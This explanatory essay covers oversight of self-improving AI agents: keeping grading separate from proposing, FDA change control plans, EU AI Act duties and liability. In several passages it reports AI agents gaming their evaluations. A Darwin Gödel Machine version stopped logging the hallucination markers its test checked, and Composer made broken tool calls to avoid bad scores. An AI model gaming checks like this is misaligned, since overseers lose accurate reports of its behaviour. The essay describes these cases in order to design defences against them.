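Someone who controls both a change and its test can get the change approved by adjusting the test, even without being dishonest. Suppose a team tries a useless change and can choose among five reasonable measures of success, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. If the measures vary independently, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results will therefore approve far more useless changes than one that picks it beforehand.

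An agent can do the same thing by altering the evidence. Salesforce recounts an experiment in which the Darwin Gödel Machine had to improve a score for avoiding hallucinations (invented information). One version stopped recording the markers that the test used to detect them, so it earned a perfect score without fixing the behaviour. The test failed to catch this, but the archive let people trace what had happened.

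When the agent proposes its own changes, its operators have to keep the final approval out of its reach. They also have to stop it from editing the test tasks, the scoring code, the logs, the alarm limits or the stored reference version, because editing any of these can make a bad change look good. Operators should also limit what the agent learns about its results on the probe set. Detailed scores after every attempt would let the improvement process fit itself to the probe tasks, even if the agent never saw them.

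Separating the proposer from the grader takes deliberate effort. According to a mid-2026 version of Foundry's documentation, the optimizer used the grading model to propose changes if the developer didn't choose a model for that job. If that model is biased toward long, confident answers, it may propose instructions that produce them and then give the results high scores. Two different models can share such a bias, so some of the evidence should come from people or from checks written as ordinary code.

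The test cases need to be separate too. When there is enough evidence, Microsoft's newer workflow divides past failures into one group for developing a change and another for testing it. Otherwise, it may use the same failures for both and report that it did. Microsoft warns developers that "evaluated" doesn't automatically mean "independently tested".

Salesforce proposes that when one AI subagent suggests a change to serve one goal, subagents with other goals should check it. For example, if a subagent suggests a way to close cases faster, another might check whether customers come back with the same problem. Salesforce also recommends simulations, regression tests, deliberately difficult cases and, often, human judgment. Cross-checking would catch some one-sided changes, but it is weaker against errors that all the subagents share. The subagents' standards can also drift, so Salesforce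 adds that the evaluators need monitoring too.

Operators can't keep the same test forever, because new kinds of failure appear. The people responsible for the product should be able to revise the test, but not at the same time as they approve a change to the agent. Microsoft notes that a new grading prompt or threshold can shift the scores even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Operators can separate the effect of the new test from the effect of the change to the agent by running the old and new tests on the same version of the agent.

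Although rolling back is the cautious choice, an agent allowed to request its own rollback could learn to do so whenever it was about to receive a bad score, much as Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls. Operators should therefore record the failure before they restore anything, and someone other than the agent should decide whether it may start learning again.

### Approval in advance for medical devices

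The United States already has a system for approving changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them. Under a law passed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

The FDA explained how this applies to AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It issued the current version, under the same title, on 18 August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. In both versions, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance consists of recommendations, but the law behind it is binding.

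Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer proposes the tests and the results that a new version must achieve, and the FDA reviews them before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer then runs the tests on each update. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. Changing the plan generally requires another FDA review, so a company can't simply relax a standard that its new version has missed.

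Under the plan, the manufacturer also has to keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. If it expects to use the same test data repeatedly, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about those data from the results. Self-improving agents need the same separation between the proposer of a change and the test. However, the manufacturer still runs the tests, and it may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, an important judgment in which it has a stake.

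Each new version is compared with both the original device and the latest modified one. This guards against much of the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated, but if the plan tolerates small losses, performance can still slowly decline after an improvement.

The plans can cover devices that update themselves automatically. The FDA recognises that these are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on automatic updates. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, and should be meant to maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. That seems to leave little room for releasing a version that the manufacturer knows will be worse while it learns. The manufacturer would have to get the device through the dip before release, on stored data or in a supervised study.

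The rules for devices built on generative AI, the kind of AI behind most of today's agents, are still unsettled. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices, which creates no new rules but asks for comments on topics including how to monitor them after release. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Other countries may also adopt change control plans, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for them in 2026 (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

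### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must pass an assessment before they go on the market, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment.

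The Act also gives people other than the provider some power to stop a system. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later behaviour.

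Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose models come under separate rules, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

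This power is poorly suited to ordinary dips. It applies to the model, which thousands of agents may share, whereas a bad memory note or prompt affects only one agent. Restricting the model would take all those agents out of service to fix a fault in one company's harness. An investigation would also take much longer than most dips last. The power is better suited to a serious risk from the model itself that its provider has failed to address.

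### Who answers to the users?

Many self-updating agents fall outside these approval systems. The online shop's support agent isn't a medical device, and it probably isn't high-risk under the EU Act. Composer helps people write code, which isn't a high-risk use in itself. Neither the FDA's plans nor the Act's rules on high-risk systems would require the operator of such an agent to set an exploration budget, keep a reference version or tell users about a trial under way. The Act requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but this doesn't tell them that the system is still learning.

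Ordinary law still applies, and it generally holds the company responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, the shop would be responsible for its agent's false delivery promises, even if a supplier's update had caused them. Whether the shop could recover the money from the supplier would depend on their contract.

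The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but a customer who lost only time would have no claim under it.

Even a customer with a valid claim may struggle to prove that the trial caused the loss. In the larger shop's refund trial, the new version failed to resolve 45 of every 100 requests, while the reference version failed on 30. About 15 of the 45 failures were due to the new version, but nobody can tell which 15, so a customer can show only a one-in-three chance that the trial caused theirs. If the shop recorded which version handled each conversation, it can avoid the problem by offering everyone whose request the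 new version failed to resolve another attempt with a human agent.

Medical-device practice suggests what users could reasonably expect to know beforehand. Healthcare Dive reports that, under the FDA's guidance, a device's label should say that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised change plan, so that users know its performance may change. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether users can decline an update, and whether patients will learn of it if the new version would have given them a meaningfully different result.

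An agent's operator could go further and offer a stable version alongside one that is still learning. Cursor could then run its trials on people who had chosen the learning version knowing that it might sometimes be worse, so those affected by a dip would have agreed to the risk. The company would still have to assign these volunteers at random to the new version or the reference version, and the results might not hold for other users.

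Not everyone an agent affects has that choice. A job applicant doesn't choose the system that screens applications, and a patient may not know which software a hospital uses. Operators have less justification for letting an agent explore on these people, and more reason to keep a new version away from them until it has at least matched the reference version elsewhere.
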